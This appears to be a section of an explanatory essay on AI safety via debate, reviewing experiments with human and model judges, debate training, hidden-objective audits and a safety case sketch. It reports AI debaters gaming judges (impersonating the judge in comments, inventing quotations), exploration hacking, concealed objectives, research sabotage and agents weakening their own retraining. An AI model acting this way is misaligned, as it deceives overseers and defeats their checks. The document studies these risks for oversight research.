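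In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against the scientific literature. Each person gave an answer, questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser over three rounds, and answered again. The adviser argued for the true answer about half the time. Each method had 448 sessions.

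Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views gained 6.9 points from debate and lost about 7.5 with the adviser. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. When the adviser was wrong and the judge was initially right, about half of the judges gave up their correct answer.

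Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. Five experiments included 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the subject. In the basic debate experiment, each person chose between the two statements before and after reading one debate.

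| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Groups, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro and colleagues | Groups, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

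The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is large, but random guessing would have scored 50%, and people still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time after debate. The improvement also may not carry over to related questions. When people read a debate about one aspect of a subject and then answered a question about another, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance.

The group figures come from combining individuals' answers in two of the experiments. Individuals in those experiments were right 61.3% of the time after debate, so debate produced most of the rise and weighted voting added only about four percentage points. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the participants deliberated and 62.2% afterwards.

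Confident judgements were more often correct, however. Of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, though they made up only 27.6% of the total. A system that ignored less confident judgements would be right more often but would leave most cases undecided. It would also give debaters a reason to make judges confident, which the debaters in this experiment were not trained to do.

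Judges also respond to how a case is presented. In a study of 369 people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation techniques alone moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

### Language models as judges

People cannot judge millions of training debates, so weaker AI models would judge most of them. Carro and colleagues had several models judge their debates, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

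These models often knew the answer already, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues therefore also told models to adopt a true or false general belief. This time Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from about 50% to 60%. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate pushed the judges further toward whatever they had been told to believe. Those with the true belief went from 91.2% to 97.1% correct, and those with the false one from 10.9% to 3.9%.

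Deliberation had the opposite effect, because judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority. In these panels, a minority judge who was right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while one who was wrong adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

Mixed panels did better, with deliberation raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges came from several models and had different personas. This fits the theoretical argument for diverse juries, although the experiment cannot show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Carro and colleagues also had their debaters defend fixed statements, so no debater was searching for a claim that would fool most of the panel, which is the attack a jury is most vulnerable to.

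*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. On 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, a strong model proposed solutions, a critic agreed or disagreed with them, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

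| Debater and judge | Task | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The points are on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The comparison is with a debater who defends the solution unopposed.

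In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. Most of the benefit came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of checking it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability.

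Further rounds of reply made no measurable difference. If a critic can point to one failing input, there may be little left to argue about. In the complexity results, longer debates are more powerful only for questions that a judge cannot settle after a single objection.

### Training against a fallible judge

In most of these experiments, the debaters were ordinary models following instructions. A model trained against a judge, however, has many chances to find the judge's errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent stops the model from exploiting those errors. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model is rewarded according to another model's verdicts.

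In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never changed and never saw the correct answers. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who submitted a solution and got a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised Alice's solution before the judge decided and got a reward if the judge rejected it.

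Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of cases, and her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when an automatic checker with the correct answers replaced the judge. The gain over the baseline's peak is small, but avoiding the later collapse matters more in practice, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

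In preliminary debates, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but it also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict them.

Bob also learned some dishonest behavior. Instructions to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, and by the end of training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its answers to fifty words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to him made this weakened judge more reliable, although extra replies had not helped the normal judge. A rebuttal may therefore help more when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge cannot easily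 check his claims.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. He made slow progress, although he could learn to recognise that verdict himself. This casts some doubt on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because recognising that a solution was wrong was not enough for Bob to convince the judge.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* repeats the 2018 image experiment with stronger controls. When the judge was fixed, a single adviser became less useful as it grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate did barely better than averaging the judge's answers over random selections of pixels. When the judges could also learn, debate and a single adviser were about equally good. An opponent may therefore help mainly by making the judge harder to exploit, without enabling the judge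 to decide the harder questions that debate can settle according to the complexity theorems.

### Questions that the experiments leave out

These experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers need them to measure accuracy. Most of the material was also short. Carro and colleagues' debates had at most 600 words, and a session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about eleven minutes. The judge usually had to choose between two statements or decide whether one solution was correct. A single fact, input or calculation could often show which side was right.

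An obfuscated argument has a false step hidden among hundreds of plausible ones, so it is hard to fit into a few hundred words. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether judges can cope with long arguments that nobody can check in full, or with debaters far more capable than themselves. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that several of their model judges were not much weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues' judge and debaters came from the same family of models and had similar training.

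Results may differ again on tasks without a clear test of success. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, summarizing their training experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the example of a coding agent that should write code that is maintainable as well as code that passes tests. People can disagree about whether code is maintainable, and may learn only years later that it was not. Kenton and colleagues warn that on such tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

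Research on AI safety contains many questions of this kind. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure will concentrate an automated researcher's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. AI systems may also make more similar mistakes than people do, because the systems share training data and methods. Ten studies that seem to confirm one another could then all contain the same error. The online version of the paper adds that debate does not yet have a good way to combine evidence with correlated errors.

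Researchers could test debate on some harder questions by choosing ones whose answers will be known later. For example, two systems could debate how an experiment will turn out before anyone runs it. This would show how well judges do when nobody knows the answer yet, though it would not help with questions whose answers never become known.

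## Questions about AI systems, sorted by what a debate needs

Experiments cannot show how well debate does on questions whose answers never become known, but the theory can narrow down which questions about AI systems it settles. The results so far suggest that a verdict deserves trust under these conditions:

- The question has a definite answer. If there is no fact about whether equality matters more than enterprise, no debate can discover it.
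- The judge can check the last step. One false belief, that 91 is prime, was enough to let Alice win every time.
- The relevant facts are available to at least one debater who would gain from showing them to the judge. Paul's recall notice stayed hidden because Olga had never heard of it.
- The argument has a stable decomposition, so that small errors among the sub-claims cannot overturn the claim. Failing that, it must be short enough for the opponent to check every step.
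- The burden of proof fits the costs of error, since it decides any question that the debate leaves open.

All this also assumes two able debaters who are really trying to win.

### Six questions

**Does this code change contain a bug?** If people agree on what the program should do, this question has a definite answer, and a debate can find it if the judge has a decisive test. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A search option was supposed to accept only True and False, so an AI coding agent added a correct-looking check that rejected anything not in the list (True, False). The option still accepted the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. A critic who noticed this could win by asking the judge to run the code with 1.

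Weak reviewers did badly without a decisive test. GPT-5.4 made 154 attempts to fix reported problems, and 101 failed the official tests, usually because something was missing. In a trial set, a small model that saw only the code changes accepted all nine incomplete ones. Giving reviewers an unchecked list of possible gaps helped them catch more bad changes but also made them reject more good ones. With such a list, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the bad changes and rejected 86% of the good ones. When reviewers saw the official test results instead, five out of six improved on both counts, and two judged all 122 remaining changes correctly. Most new code has no official tests, though, and a system that relied on automatically written tests caught 76% of bad changes but rejected 66% of good ones. A judge can therefore rely on a reported bug after seeing the code fail a valid test, but if the critic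 finds no bug, the code may still have one.

**Is this long proof correct?** This question too has a definite answer, and a judge can check each step. But one wrong step invalidates a proof, so it has no stable decomposition. Debate therefore needs the cross-examination that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, in which Alice writes out every step and Bob can check them all. If Alice leaves gaps that Bob cannot fill, she can hide an obfuscated argument in them, and a verdict in her favour is weak evidence that the proof is correct. A proof checker such as Lean makes a debate about the steps unnecessary. People may still disagree about whether the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, but that usually depends on a few definitions, which they can debate in full.

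**Is this research result sound?** Li and colleagues describe an AI agent that does a quantitative social science project. Its instructions may omit some rules of good practice, such as the rule against calculating statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then writing up the most surprising one. If the agent tests 200 subgroups with no real effect, about ten will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A paper about one of these might contain no false sentences. Bob can refute it by showing the judge the other 199 tests, but only if he has the agent's full records.

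Debate is fairly good at bringing out documents that the judge has not seen. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, most of the positive findings about debate come from experiments in which the judge lacks such documents. But even full records may not be enough to show whether research is sound. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full research records did not do significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. A verdict that a result is sound means that the result survived the objections the critic could find in the records.

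When a judge cannot tell good research from bad, the burden of proof largely determines the verdict. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models, without any debate, whether 1,099 proposals for machine-learning research were methodologically sound, and compared the answers with peer reviewers' scores. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When told to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones.

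There were 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones. On these averages, the instruction with the stricter burden of proof does less harm if approving an unsound proposal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. But if it is more than about 2.5 times as bad, rejecting every proposal unread would do even less harm. The stricter instruction changed which mistakes the models made but did not make them better at distinguishing sound proposals from unsound ones.

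**Does this model have a hidden objective?** The evidence may be available only to the model itself, and it may not reveal it. If the debaters are two copies of the model, both may hide the objective, even though the rules make them opponents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator could talk to a model and make ten guesses per attempt. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a newer method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers chose those seven from thirteen because they clearly showed the planted behaviour.

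An outside critic can show that a hidden behaviour exists by giving the judge prompts that bring it out. It may be harder to show that the behaviour comes from an objective. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, note that detecting deception depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is difficult.

A verdict that there is no hidden objective is weaker. Suppose 10% of models have one, and an investigator finds 58% of these and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has about a 4.5% chance of having a hidden objective. The chance is higher if real models hide their objectives better than the test models did.

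**Will this plan turn out well over decades?** Nobody can find out before the judge has to decide. If the plan is to hand most AI safety research over to AI systems, a debate might show that it needs more computing power than its supporters can get, which would be a good reason to reject it. If the debate finds no such problem, the verdict is still only an estimate. People also have to agree on what "well" means, or they will be debating values too.

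Baig and colleagues studied the easier task of picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They kept 92 pairs in which experienced researchers, after discussion, had confidently given the two proposals clearly different scores. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model did so 60% of the time. Nobody had carried out the projects, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the researchers could predict which ones would succeed.

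**Which of two outcomes is better?** Suppose one AI policy would make everyone slightly richer, while another would make the poorest people much richer and everyone else slightly poorer. The debaters may agree on all the figures and still disagree about which outcome is better. There may be no definite answer, and even if there is, the judge has no agreed way to check it. The verdict shows how the judge ranked the values involved. A debate can do better when one outcome comes out ahead on every ranking, as the claim that Hal was justified did.

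| Question | The condition that matters most | What a verdict would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Does this code change contain a bug? | The judge can check the last step if there is a decisive test | "Yes": the judge saw the code fail. "No": the critic found no bug |
| Is this long proof correct? | There is no stable decomposition, so the opponent must check every step | Reliable if the opponent could do so, and otherwise weak |
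| Is this research result sound? | The critic needs the full records | The result did or did not survive the critic's objections |
| Does this model have a hidden objective? | Only the model may have the relevant facts | "Yes": the judge saw evidence of one. "No": a search failed |
| Will this plan turn out well over decades? | Nobody has the relevant facts yet | An estimate, unless the debate exposed a fatal flaw |
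| Which of two outcomes is better? | There may be no definite answer | How the judge ranked the values |

### A safety case built on debate

Developers want debate to produce systems that behave acceptably, which takes more than correct verdicts on individual questions. In the UK AISI safety case sketch, Marie Buhl and three colleagues set out what a developer would have to show. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent spends about twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing work that would take a human one or two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre.

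The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

1. Debate training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the agent is in use, because the company keeps debating its work and retraining it.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

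**Playing well.** Training can reward only the moves an agent tries, so it cannot teach Bob to use a good objection that he knows but never raises. An agent might withhold moves deliberately to avoid being changed, which researchers call exploration hacking. The safety case therefore needs exploration guarantees, evidence that the agents are not passing up strategies that would earn much higher rewards. One idea is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that she had not been holding back. UK AISI does not yet know how to get robust guarantees.

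A commenter on the forum version of the UK AISI sketch argued that this requirement contains most of the original problem. Suppose a model knows a password that the judge could check. Random exploration would almost never find the password, so a full guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals it anyway. A developer who could make a model reveal everything it knows that people can verify would already have solved much of alignment. The commenter thought developers could handle some exploration hacking at limited levels of capability, but doubted they could get a worst-case guarantee. He also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which would make it hard to know when they were good enough.

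**Giving correct answers.** Even perfect play leads to false answers if the judges reward them. The case therefore needs good human input, and Wei Dai doubted people could give it on unfamiliar questions. UK AISI expects random mistakes to average out over training, but not systematic ones. In practice, AI models would simulate most of the human judgements, so the developer would also have to show that these models do not misrepresent people, perhaps in collusion with the agent. The sketch excludes questions of value and assumes a debate protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments. Like the physicist's intuition, a good researcher's sense of what will work may be hard to defend step by step.

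**Limiting the harm.** The sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where a few errors can do little harm before the company retrains the agent. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and gets 0.1% of them wrong at random. If it takes ten bad actions to sabotage the research, the chance of reaching ten before a reset is about one in ten million. If one bad action is enough, the chance is 63%.

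These figures depend on the errors being random. Over 1,000 runs, an agent with the same error rate makes about 1,000 errors. If it could choose when to make them, it could make ten in each of 100 runs and none in the other 900. So besides an average error rate, the developer needs a limit on the errors in any single run, and needs the resets to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs.

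In a high-stakes setting, such as control of a power grid, one error could be a disaster, so even a small error rate is not harmless, and retraining the agent after its first serious error would be too late. The developer would need some other assurance that an agent that behaved well in training will also behave well in use. UK AISI suggests generating several possible actions and checking them before the agent takes any, but is far from confident that this will work.

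They conclude that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques". In the forum discussion, one of the UK AISI authors agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part. The agent might, for example, persuade people to relax the precautions or interfere with its own retraining. The author still hoped for a period when other safeguards could prevent this while debate caught subtler sabotage.

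A company would also have to revise such a case as the system and its uses changed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises some of the work on alignment safety cases from a safety engineering standpoint. It describes safety cases as dynamic documents and objects to turning them into fixed rules.

### Correct verdicts and unsafe systems

Even if debate gave the correct verdict on every question people asked about a system, the system could still be unsafe, most simply because nobody asked about the danger. A verdict that one code change has no bug does not show what the agent that wrote it will do with its next task. UK AISI's list of open problems includes how far honest answers to questions lead to good actions.

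A debater can also do harm while telling the truth. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe can prove this with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but also comes to suspect the maintenance crew. The debate was not about the cause of the damage, so the other debater had no reason to dispute the suggestion. Similarly, an AI research agent could steer its employer away from certain experiments by choosing which true results to report.

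The paper models a debater who reports many probabilities and shifts each one slightly toward the hint. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until the judge has the whole hint. The paper's partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average shift over many rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can expose a steady shift one-tenth the size of the smallest that a single-round check could detect. This requires more work from the judge and does not address every way of choosing among true statements.

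A theorem that debate can certify an answer does not show that training will produce a system that finds that answer, as Lechner and colleagues stress.

### Whether to deploy a given model

Most important questions about AI systems mix several of the classes above. A debate can still help with these questions by separating the parts and settling some of them. Settling the easy parts may make people too confident about the rest, but a debate can also show them which parts are still open.

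Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent change the software that hospitals use for prescriptions, without a person approving each change. The decision depends on questions such as these:

- Does the agent's code contain dangerous bugs?
- Was the company's trial of the agent sound?
- Does the agent have a hidden objective?
- Will hospital staff still notice its mistakes after five years in which it has made very few?
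- How much of doctors' time would it have to save to justify one additional serious prescribing error?

The reply works well if the agent is clearly not ready. If a critic showed the judge that one of the agent's changes doubles the dose of a common drug, that would be enough to stop the release for now, even with the other questions unanswered. Hardly any ranking of values would favour releasing the agent in that state. Showing that the hospitals should use the agent is harder, because it requires acceptable answers to all the questions together.

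Suppose next that the critic finds no bugs and that the trial was well run. If there is still a 4.5% chance that the agent has a hidden objective that would make it unsafe, nobody can be more than 95.5% confident that it is safe. If a wrongful release would be 99 times as bad as a wrongful delay, release requires 99% confidence that the agent is safe. The company should therefore lose the debate about release, however many debates about the code it has won.

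The parts also affect one another. An agent with a hidden objective might have recognised that it was in a trial and behaved well for that reason. The debate would still have settled how often the agent failed in the trial, but those results would be poor evidence of how it will behave in hospitals. The company might also leave out the hidden objective when it divides the question, so the critic must be allowed to add parts.

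The objection is therefore right that settling some of the parts may not settle the decision. But knowing which part is blocking the release can help the company change its proposal. It could start with one hospital, have a pharmacist approve each change, and make every change easy to undo. If these precautions made a wrongful release only nine times as bad as a wrongful delay, the threshold would fall to 90%. The company could meet it if all the other doubts together lowered the 95.5% by less than about five percentage points.

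The debate would still not have settled whether the agent has a hidden objective, but the hospital could use the agent without knowing this, as long as the pharmacists keep reading the changes carefully after they have approved several thousand good ones. Whether they will is again a question about the future that neither debater can answer.
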